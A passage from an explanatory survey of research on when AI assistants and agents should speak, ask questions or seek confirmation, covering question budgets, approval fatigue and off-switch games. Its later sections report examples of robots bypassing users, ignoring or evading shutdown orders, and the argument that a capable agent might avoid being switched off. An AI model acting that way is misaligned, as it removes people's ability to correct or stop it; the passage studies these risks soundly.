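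The participants also had little to do when Jarvis raised its hand, because a member of the research team led every meeting and gave it permission to speak. Someone who had to notice the raised hand and respond to it while making an argument might like it less.

The hand also caused delays. The typical wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but one wait in ten lasted more than 50 seconds, and Jarvis dropped nine responses because nobody called on it within a minute. Sometimes a person had already given the right answer by the time Jarvis spoke.

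Even so, a group might accept the delay to spare someone's feelings. One participant found it "a little embarrassing" when Jarvis kept correcting them in front of the others. A raised hand gives people a chance to correct themselves or to let a small mistake pass. Fourteen people said the overall amount of interruption was about right, five said it was too much and four said it was too little.

### Help for writers and programmers

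In Google DeepMind's *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), users decide more of the timing. For a week, 16 people at a large software company wrote in an editor with AI "partners" that they could design. A writer could, for instance, set up an Evidence Partner and tell it to suggest evidence when a claim needs an example.

The editor may offer help when the writer has stopped typing for five seconds, has just finished a sentence, or has selected some text and left it selected. A language model then reads the draft and the last 15 seconds of typing, and chooses at most two partners whose conditions the writer has met. Each appears as a small tag beside the text. If the writer keeps typing, the tag fades and disappears after 15 seconds. If the writer clicks on it, the partner asks a question, such as which tennis player's training would illustrate the point. It changes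 the text only if the writer tells it to, and the writer can undo the change.

The editor combines ideas from earlier research. The end of a sentence is a small task boundary, and people can ignore a fading tag more easily than a window they have to close. Writers also describe in words when they want help, which is easier than choosing a probability. But a pause is still ambiguous, as it was for Lumière.

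The researchers wanted to explore how people would use such partners, not to measure how well they work. They didn't compare the tags with help that people have to ask for, or with tags at other moments. All 16 participants already used AI for writing at least once a week, so they may have been more tolerant of it than most writers.

Programmers often leave clearer signs that they need help, such as an error message. This may be why ProACT improved the quality of GPT-5.4's messages less in programming discussions (by 0.4 points on a five-point scale) than in committee discussions (1.3 points). Yang and colleagues suggest that a plain reply already works fairly well when someone has asked a technical question and posted the error. *PRISM*'s model, which was trained mostly on programming, scored slightly higher on programming than on writing (F1 of 85% against 83%). Neither result comes from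 programmers using the assistant as they worked, so neither shows how much it would have disturbed them.

### Can models stand in for people?

Testing an assistant on people is slow, so researchers often use one language model to judge another. In *PRISM*'s main test, three models voted on whether a person needed help and would accept it. Their votes matched the majority opinion of seven volunteers on 89% of 229 events, compared with about 62% expected by chance. One of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1, had also been used to train *PRISM*'s model, but *PRISM*'s model still beat DeepSeek-R1 by about three points on F1 when other models or the volunteers did the judging.

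The agreement between models and volunteers is fairly good evidence that models can substitute for human judges. But the volunteers were reading records of someone else's actions. In Fogarty and colleagues' office study, bystanders tended to judge people more interruptible than those people said they were. The models and volunteers could agree with each other and still share that bias.

ProACT's results are a stronger reason for caution. The judge, a small version of GPT-5.4, approved 65% of the plain model's replies at moments labelled for silence and 83.5% of ProACT's silences at moments labelled for speaking. Yang and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that many of these silences were reasonable, and they may be partly right, since people in PITCH often disagreed too. But a judge that usually approves of both speaking and silence is of little use for assessing timing. The labels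 are also uncertain, because models chose most of them and two students reviewed only 694 of the 3,244 examples.

PITCH suggests that model judges do better with hindsight. When the models could read the whole chat, the turn they chose was acceptable to 77% of a group's members on average, about the same as 76% for a turn chosen by one of the members. A model that can't choose the right moment live may therefore still recognize it afterwards. A judge that sees only the conversation so far has the same disadvantage as the assistant it is judging, and may also mistake a relevant message for a well-timed one.

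Using conversations that a model invents is harder to defend. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that such conversations don't resemble real group conversations. A transcript, real or invented, also doesn't record when people would have welcomed a comment that nobody made. Jarvis's scripts worked fairly well because the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a mistake.

Real people's judgments have limits as well. Wang and colleagues had to assume that a new message would not change the rest of the chat, although a message about hotel prices might well change the plan. They also asked about each message separately. Each chat had 11 possible messages on average, and a group that found a good place for every one might still have been annoyed to receive them all.

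## When should an agent stop work to ask its user a question?

An assistant in a group chat can stay silent and leave the plan to others, but one that has been given a job must guess whatever the user left out if it doesn't ask. For example, a user who wants a hotel booked for "next Friday" could mean this week or the week after. Asking interrupts the user, but a wrong guess could leave them without a room. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) warn that unwarranted assumptions may lead agents to produce worse results, misuse their tools and waste computing power.

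### What an answer is worth

A question is worth asking if the answer would improve the agent's choice enough to outweigh the user's trouble in answering. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Suppose an assistant is making a booking and estimates a 0.7 probability that the user means the later of two dates. A booking for the right date is worth 10 points and one for the wrong date 2, because the user can still change it. Booking the likelier date without asking has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If the assistant asks, it will book the right date and get 10 points, a gain of 2.4. If the trouble of answering counts as a loss of 1 point, the assistant should ask.

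If the assistant's guess has a 0.95 probability of being right, guessing is worth 9.6 points on average and the user's answer would add only 0.4, so the assistant should book without asking. But if the room is non-refundable and a wrong booking is worth −20, guessing is worth 8.5 and the answer would add 1.5, so the assistant should ask. An agent that asks only when its confidence is below 90% would book without asking in both cases.

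In general,

value of a question = Σ p(answer) × (expected utility of the best action after that answer) − (expected utility of the best action now)

A question has no value if no answer would change what the agent does. Horvitz assumed a utility for asking when he set his thresholds for asking and acting, whereas this formula calculates that utility from what the answers would change.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had language models calculate whether a question was worth asking. The model estimates a probability for each thing the user might want. For each possible question, it predicts the answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and works out how much better its choice would be. It asks the question that would improve its choice the most, and acts once no question would improve it by more than a fixed penalty for asking.

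The tests covered guessing games, choosing flights and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 settings, even though the rivals were tuned to each setting. One test combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing an illness, worth 10. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores after deducting points for its questions.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
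|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best competing method never asked. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain. The model did worse, probably because it overestimated how much it would learn from the answers. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less well calibrated for illnesses than for animals.

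### A limit on questions

Designers can also limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave agents an interruption budget, a cap on how many optional questions they may ask the user during a task. An agent doesn't have to use the whole budget, but once the budget runs out, the software blocks further optional questions and prompts the agent to rely on what it knows and on sensible defaults. Logins and confirmations that company policy requires don't count toward the budget.

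A count treats all questions alike, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate a user-attention cost, which charges extra for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking:

A = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

The sum covers all the optional questions in a session. A language model scores each one for readability (r, from 0 to 20) and value (v, from 0 to 10). A question gets a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. A question with a readability of 16 and a value of 8 gets a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The penalty rises to 2.2 for an equally clear question with no value, such as one the user has already answered.

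To check this measure, two people compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation that scored higher on it to be more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their judgments almost as well (74%), while readability alone did little better than chance (57%). But the paired conversations differed little in readability, so this was a weak test of readability. The two people were also reading other people's conversations, which may be less tiring than answering the questions.

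Zhang and colleagues then tested eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks, with another model playing the customer. Without a limit, agents asked an average of 2.8 optional questions per session. The table shows the results when they asked fewer.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward (out of 100) | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
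|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

Agents with a hard limit on questions kept 86–94% of the reward, but even agents that never asked anything kept 72%. Agents limited to one question lost about half of what they had gained by asking. A hard limit still worked much better than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

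Customers also had to answer about 3.7 required requests per session, which the budget didn't cover. A customer who has just confirmed their identity and their order may not care which questions were optional. If each required request counts as one unit, budgets cut the total by only 17% to 38%.

### How much reward is a quiet hour worth?

Whether a budget is worth the lost reward depends on how much the user minds being asked. Zhang and colleagues define utility as

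U = R − λA

where R is the task reward on a scale from 0 to 1, A is the attention cost, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. The break-even λ is the value at which two policies are equally good.

With no limit on questions, agents earned a reward of 0.494 and used 4.42 units of the user's attention. With a limit of three questions, they earned 0.466 and used 2.84 units. The limit therefore lowered reward by 0.028 and saved 1.58 units, so the break-even λ is 0.028 / 1.58, or about 0.018 of reward per unit of attention. For a limit of one question, it is 0.022. Users are better off with a limit if they would give up more than about 0.02 of reward to avoid one unit. Since a typical question used about 1.5 units, that is roughly like accepting three more failures in every 100 tasks to be spared one question per task.

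The same averages give a rough guide to how strict the budget should be. Cutting it from two questions to one loses about 3.3 points of reward per unit saved, and cutting it from one to none loses about 5.8. Someone with a λ of 0.03 should therefore allow two questions, someone with 0.05 should allow one, and someone with 0.1 would do better with an agent that never asks. The formula could also be a training objective, with λA as a penalty, but a designer would first have to choose λ.

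The best question budget also depends on the model. At a λ of 0.03, GPT-6 Astra did best with three questions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B with two, and the other five models with one. GPT-6 Astra gained 7.8 points of reward per unit of attention cost and Grok 4.6 gained 7.3, while none of the other six gained more than 3.3. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, whereas GPT-6 Astra asked only 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points. A budget that suits one model may therefore be too strict for its successor.

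### Choosing which questions to ask

An agent limited to one question can still waste it, so Zhang and colleagues added memory-guided review. When the agent drafts a question, a second call to the same model checks it against a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. The reviewer approves the question, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it.

With the same budgets, review cut the attention cost by another 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with value scores of 4 or below, but only 5% of those with scores of 8 or above. Without the memory, review led to lower reward and less valuable questions than a plain budget with the same attention cost.

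Review also blocked questions that agents should have asked. In the shopping tasks, it treated the options on a product page as evidence of the customer's preferences, although a list of waist sizes doesn't show which one the customer wears. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, the average shopping reward of three models rose from 40.0 to 45.2. Even agents with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of what shoppers wanted but hadn't mentioned, so asking too few useful questions seems to have been a bigger problem there than asking too many useless ones.

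Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate based on Dong and colleagues' value of information, but it didn't reduce the attention cost in customer service. On a 100-point scale, attention cost was 29.5 with unrestricted asking and 30.7 with the gate, while reward fell from 49.4 to 47.4. The gate estimated how much an answer would raise the agent's confidence in its best interpretation, not how much it would improve the result. Among the questions that passed the gate's test, its estimates didn't correlate with the judge's value scores. Outside the shopping tasks, the gate also let through questions that still failed its test after two revisions.

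A stricter version did reduce the number of questions. But when three models used the gate within a budget, their questions scored 8.8 points lower for value (out of 100) than those of models with only the budget. This is better evidence against the adaptation than against the principle, but it shows that the right rule does little for an agent that can't estimate how valuable an answer would be.

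All of these results come from simulated users and depend on how readily those users share details. With GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one question, review raised reward by 11.7 points when customers gave details only on request, but lowered it by 2.5 points when customers followed the tests' original instructions. Budgets reduced the demand on users' attention in both cases. In a separate set of research tasks, where users held many more clues, budgets of one to eight questions reduced that demand by only 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points.

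The simulation also doesn't account for interruptions. It treats a question as demanding the same attention from someone who has started another job as from someone who is waiting for it.

### Early and late answers

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it back at different points, set relative to the number of steps the same model took with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information, so only the timing of the answer varied.

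The missing information was of four types. A goal is what the user wants, such as a spreadsheet rather than another file format. An input is where to find the data, a constraint is a rule such as a date range, and context is background knowledge. The table shows how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts, both on short tasks using software tools and on programming tasks.

| Missing information | Tasks | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
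|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tools | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal | Programming | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input | Tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Input | Programming | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint | Tools | 12% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| Constraint | Programming | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Context | Tools | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Context | Programming | 75% | 92% | 67% | 92% | 67% |

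In the tool tasks, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by the halfway point the answer had lost nearly all its value. The goal affects almost every later step. In one task, agents that learned 10% of the way through that the user wanted a spreadsheet file produced one from the outset. Agents that learned this at 90% had all already finished the job in the wrong format.

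Inputs lost value more gradually, partly because an agent can often find them itself, for example by searching a database for the right table. Constraints in the programming tasks also lost value slowly. In the tool tasks, agents did no better when they knew the constraint from the start, so those results provide no evidence about timing. The context results come from only five task-model combinations for tools and 12 for programming. Programming agents did worse with full context than without it, probably by chance.

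Gulati and colleagues' figures show that a late answer can still help an agent, which contradicts the claim in their summary that any answer after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. In programming tasks, learning the goal 90% of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%. Late answers did leave agents worse off than no answer in the tool tasks, but that result rests on only 28 combinations of task and model. In a third set of tasks, which imitated office work, agents failed so often that timing made little difference.

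In the same study, three models decided for themselves when to ask questions during 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although the instructions had warned all three that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but successfully completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may time their questions better.

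An agent should therefore clarify the goal before it does much work. Interrupting then is also likely to disturb the user less, because they have just handed over the job and may not have started anything else. The agent can look for missing inputs itself first, but if it can't find them, it should ask well before the halfway point.

### How often deployed agents stop

Real users can interrupt an agent as well as answer its questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

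People who had used the agent for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of its turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Experienced users also let the agent work without asking them to approve each action in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. The experienced users seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble.

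The table lists the commonest reasons for each kind of stop.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
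| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Nearly a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, and an earlier question might have prevented some of them. But we can't tell from these figures whether Claude Code stopped at the right moments or asked too many questions. Claude also classified the reasons itself. Programmers can test an agent's work as it goes along, so people who use agents for other jobs may want more questions or fewer.

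### Confirming what can't be undone

Requests for approval serve a different purpose from questions of taste. An agent asks which colour to use in a chart because it doesn't know which one the user prefers. If it guesses wrong, the user can change the colour. When an agent asks whether to delete a folder of photographs, it may already be almost certain of the answer. Asking lets the user catch a mistake before the photographs are deleted, and leaves the decision to their owner.

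Value of information is a poor guide here because it is calculated from the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure of the date for the non-refundable hotel room. By its own estimate, guessing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 points and an answer would add only 0.3, so it books without asking. But if it is right only 90% of the time in such cases, guessing is worth 7 points and an answer would add 3. The more overconfident the agent is, the less likely it is to ask. Designers therefore have good reason to require confirmation by a fixed rule and not count it against the question budget, as Zhang and colleagues did for confirmations that company policy required.

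But people who get too many confirmation requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and it resembles doctors' alert fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that anyone is careless.

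Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company was testing its own product. People may also take more care with their own files than in a test environment, but that wouldn't explain why testers refused less often later in a session.

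Agents could ask for confirmation much less often. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an automatic check handled the routine steps, users would have more attention for the few that matter. Users seem to look more closely at some requests already, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They may reject some safe plans just because they prefer a different one.

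An agent also needs to know what to do if nobody answers. If it asked what colour to make a chart, it can pick one, tell the user and carry on. But if it asked whether to delete photographs, it should leave them alone and work on something else.

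## How could restraint be built into an agent's objective?

Designers can build restraint into an agent's objective by lowering its score when it disturbs someone. Permissions, thresholds and question budgets work differently, by blocking or filtering what the agent would otherwise do.

### Subtracting the disturbance

A simple objective subtracts two kinds of disturbance from the value of the task:

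U = B − w₁ × I − w₂ × C

B is the value of the task, I measures how much an interruption disrupts the person, and C measures how uncomfortably close a robot comes. I and C depend on the person and the situation. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much task value the agent should give up to avoid one unit of I and one unit of C, respectively.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the laundry robot counts one unit of C for every 10 cm it comes inside the distance a person prefers. Someone on the sofa prefers 60 cm, and the robot would have to pass at 40 cm, so C is 2. Going in during the conversation also adds 3 units of interruption. If the robot waits until the conversation ends, it interrupts less and has room to pass at 50 cm, but the laundry is less useful by then. The table shows the total score when both weights are 0.5, 1, 4 or 10.

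| Action | B | I | C | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 4 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go in now | 10 | 3 | 2 | **7.5** | 5 | −10 | −40 |
| Wait, then go in | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | **6** | 0 | −12 |
| Leave the basket by the door | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.5 | **2** | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The robot should go in at once if the weight is below about 0.67, wait if it is between 0.67 and 2.67, and leave the basket by the door if it is between 2.67 and 8. Above 8 it should do nothing, which makes it useless whenever anyone is nearby, though it would still put the laundry away in an empty house, where I and C are zero.

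Even with a good weight, the robot can choose the wrong action if its estimates of I and C are wrong for the person. At a weight of 0.8, the robot should wait, because waiting scores 6.4 and going in scores 6. But if the person on the sofa didn't mind a robot at 40 cm, C would be 0 for both actions, and going in would score 7.6 against 7.2 for waiting.

*Proactive Service Agents*, the survey that treats authorization as a fixed limit, proposes a longer objective that adds long-term benefits the user endorses and subtracts separate penalties for questions, lost privacy and mistakes that someone has to undo. It also treats timing as a series of choices. An agent that stays silent can still speak later, so the value of silence includes the value of those later chances. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much a result one step later counts compared with the same result now.

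Suppose speaking now is worth 5 points. If the agent stays silent, the next step has a 0.7 chance of being a quiet moment, when speaking would be worth 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, silence is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 8 = 5.04 points, so the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.8, silence is worth 4.48 points, so the agent should speak.

The length of a time step also affects how patient an agent is. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that makes a decision every second counts a benefit one minute away at only 55% of its value. Such an agent could interrupt people even if its designers had set the interruption penalty correctly.

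### When a penalty teaches an agent to do nothing

A penalty for interrupting is easy to add, and it still lets an agent interrupt for something important. *PRISM* reduced unwanted offers, which is some of the better evidence for this approach, although its tests assessed whether people would accept an offer, not how much it disturbed them.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how a penalty can fail during training. Its assistants helped a simulated person build houses in a game based on Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. The person knew what the finished house should look like, but the assistants had to work it out. Each correct change earned a point and each incorrect one lost a point.

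The researchers first trained assistants with PPO, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they tend to raise the score. Early in training, an assistant's changes were usually wrong, so the clearest pattern for it to learn was that touching blocks lost points. The assistants built little or nothing. With the basic version, the simulated person needed 203 actions per house, about the same as the 200 they needed alone. Even the best of several tuned versions built only 7% of the house.

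The penalty for a wrong block was no larger than the reward for a right one, so the penalty wasn't weighted too heavily. The assistants had learned to hold back before they had learned to help. A household assistant that never interrupts dinner might have the same problem. To find out, designers would have to test whether it speaks when someone clearly needs it, not just count its interruptions.

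### Penalties and limits

A hard limit works differently from a penalty. Suppose one assistant may interrupt up to twice a day, and another may interrupt any number of times but loses 5 points each time. For simplicity, both know the day's messages in advance.

| Value of the day's messages | Limit of two | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 4, 2 | Sends 9 and 6 | Sends 9 and 6 |
| 9, 8, 7 | Sends 9 and 8 | Sends all three |
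| 3, 2, 1 | Sends 3 and 2 | Sends none |

On the day with four messages, any penalty between 4 and 6 would lead to the same choices as the limit. Economists call such a penalty a shadow price. But the shadow price changes with the messages, so a fixed penalty and a fixed limit lead to different choices on the other two days.

A limit is easier for the user to understand and check than a penalty, and designers don't have to assign a point value to a quiet dinner. In the question-budget tests described earlier, which used simulated customers, agents with a limit kept most of their task reward. However, a limit blocks the message worth 7 on a busy day and allows a message worth 2 on a quiet one. A real assistant also learns of its messages one at a time, so it may use up its limit before the important one arrives. Designers could combine a limit with a small penalty and exempt emergencies from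 both.

The budgets in *Proactive Service Agents* are looser than a daily cap. They limit the average total across possible outcomes, so an agent could exceed its budget on some days. They also discount later interruptions. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an interruption ten steps from now uses about 35% as much of the budget as an immediate one, so an agent could stay within budget partly by delaying interruptions. Someone who wants no more than two interruptions a day needs a limit that counts each one fully.

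Authorization is stricter in the survey's scheme because the agent must obey it at every step. The agent keeps a record of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. That record changes only when the user verifiably gives, changes or withdraws consent. If someone accepts ten dinner suggestions, the agent may conclude that they like its suggestions, but it still can't order the food without their consent.

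### A reason to let people decide

Penalties and limits require designers to say in advance what counts as a disturbance. Designers can instead leave the agent uncertain about what the person wants. In an assistance game, the person and the agent share a reward, but at first only the person knows what earns it. The agent therefore has a reason to watch what the person does, ask questions and accept corrections.

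Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a small version of this. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. It has three choices:

- **Act** without letting the person intervene, which is worth E[U] on average, where E means the expected value.
- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Wait**, by telling the person what it plans and letting them allow it or switch the robot off.

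A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], and the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Let U be the value of the robot's action to the person. The robot's expected gain from waiting for the person to decide can't be negative, because the robot has to make one choice for all the values U might have, while the person can choose correctly for each. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both acting and switching off.

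*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the same model covers any decision an agent might leave to a human supervisor, so it also applies to a robot asking to enter a room. Suppose entering has a 0.8 chance of being worth 4 points and a 0.2 chance of being worth −6. Entering without asking is worth 2 points on average. If the robot asks, it enters only when it is welcome, which is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points on average. Asking therefore gains 1.2 points, which gives the robot a reason to ask even if no designer has added a rule requiring it.

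The building game gives the best evidence that assistance games can work outside small examples. After PPO failed, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that predicted the person's actions and the resulting rewards, then used those predictions to plan. The simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair finished 80% of the house instead of 71%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant built some walls too high. When the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

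That is a good example of learning from a correction. But the score counted only blocks, so an assistant that kept walking in front of the player would have lost no points. In an assistance game, the assistant is penalized for disturbing the person only if the shared reward counts disturbance.

### Why deference can fade

The off-switch game assumes that answering is no burden to the person. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, note that Freedman and Gleave showed the main results depend on this assumption. It is false for a robot in a doorway. If the burden of answering is 1 point for the people on the sofa, the gain from asking falls from 1.2 points to 0.2. If the burden is 2 points, the robot gets a higher expected score by going in without asking. A designer who penalises questions but forgets to penalise entering the room could therefore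 make the robot more intrusive.

The gain from asking also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident that it is welcome. With a 0.99 chance of being welcome, going in is worth 3.90 points and asking is worth 3.96, so even a slight inconvenience of answering outweighs the gain of 0.06.

People also make mistakes. If they give the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking is still better than acting without asking when the chance of being welcome is 0.8 (2.76 points against 2), but not when it is 0.99 (3.56 against 3.90). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

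For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a condition for waiting:

σ² × s > |μ| × q

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and q is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain of the action's value, or when the person responds more reliably to that value. It has more reason to decide without them when it strongly believes the action is good or bad.

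In simulations, a robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. With too much uncertainty, it deferred more but achieved less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't build in the right amount of restraint by making a robot as uncertain as possible.

An essay on LessWrong, *updated deference*, raises a more basic objection. A capable agent could learn everything that people's behaviour reveals about what they want, and it would then have no further reason to defer. If it foresaw this, it might avoid being switched off now so that it could act on its own later. A reply on the Alignment Forum argues that this isn't a strong argument against giving agents uncertain objectives, but accepts that the approach may have other problems that can't be solved.

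For everyday chores, people want a robot to ask somewhat less over time. A robot that has put the towels in the same cupboard for a year shouldn't ask where they go. The danger is that a robot will also stop asking when it is confident but wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. In half of the faulty cases, or 5% overall, the robot ignores an order to shut down and the person loses 50 points. This averages to a loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points the person can gain at most. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to do well whichever possible goal is right.

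When Carey added a rule that made the robot always obey a shutdown order, the person could gain 0.9 points on average. But if the faulty robot could avoid the place where the order would reach it, it did. Rewarding the robot for shutting down made it shut down even when it was working properly. A household robot therefore needs a stop command that doesn't depend on its objective. Designers should also check whether a robot that keeps its distance is avoiding people who might stop it.

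### When each side knows something different

Even a rational person may lack information that the agent has. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has found code that would delete a user's unwanted files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely.

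| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the user does best by saying no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, so the assistant has a reason to bypass the user even though the user makes no mistakes.

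This problem disappears if the assistant says which version the code is for. The user can then allow only the two combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2 points. But Garber and colleagues also show that partial communication can make an agent defer less. A robot that asks to come in should therefore say why it matters, for example that the basket contains the shirt someone needs in ten minutes, so that the people on the sofa don't have to guess.

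### Keeping people's options open

An agent can also help without working out what the person wants. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", rewards an agent for increasing a person's ability to affect their surroundings. The agent removes obstacles so that the person can reach their goal themselves.

When every action has a predictable result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations they could reach in a given number of steps. Suppose a robot is standing in a doorway, and someone in the hallway can reach only two places in the next few seconds. If the robot moves aside, they can reach eight. Their empowerment rises from log₂ 2 = 1 to log₂ 8 = 3, so the robot earns 2 points even though it doesn't know where they were going.

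The original measure takes a lot of computation, so *AvE* also uses a quicker approximation. Another weakness of the measure is that it counts places the person doesn't want to go. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) addresses both problems with a method that learns which situations tend to follow from a person's actions, and rewards the agent for increasing the influence of those actions. The method is meant to help people reach the situations they want without an explicit model of their goals.

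These methods suit an agent that shouldn't take over or block the way, but they are less suited to preventing interruptions. Someone reading by a window may not be trying to change anything, and an assistant that read out ten ideas for the afternoon might give them more options but disturb their reading. Empowering one person can also disturb another. Opening the living-room door gives the person in the hallway somewhere to go, but ends the privacy of the two people inside. An objective based on empowerment would still need a penalty for interruption.

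Some researchers have proposed penalties for side effects, meaning lasting changes that a job didn't require. Such a penalty would discourage the laundry robot from pushing a chair into the hallway and leaving it there. If designers measure changes against how the room was when the robot started, the robot could reduce its penalty by putting back a mug that a reader had moved. It is safer to compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, because the reader would have moved the mug anyway.

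A side-effect penalty covers only some of the ways a robot can disturb people. A robot that drives between two people who are talking may end their conversation without making any lasting change to the room. Like other penalties, a side-effect penalty that is too large would keep the robot from doing anything.

### What acceptance rewards

Whether someone accepts an offer is one of the easiest training signals to record. *Proactive Agent* (2025) trained a model to imitate the judgement of annotators who had marked an assistant's proposed tasks as accepted or rejected. An agent trained on this signal has a reason to avoid offers that people would refuse, but people also accept offers for reasons other than finding them useful.

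Suppose an assistant can make someone an offer either while they are planning the week or while they are slumped on the sofa after work. During planning they accept 40% of offers, and each accepted offer is worth 5 points to them. On the sofa they accept 80%, because saying yes ends the conversation fastest, but they regret so many that an accepted offer is worth −0.5 points on average. Refusing an offer loses them 1 point in both settings.

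| | Planning the week | Slumped on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 40% | 80% |
| Average value to the person | 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 | 0.8 × (−0.5) − 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 |

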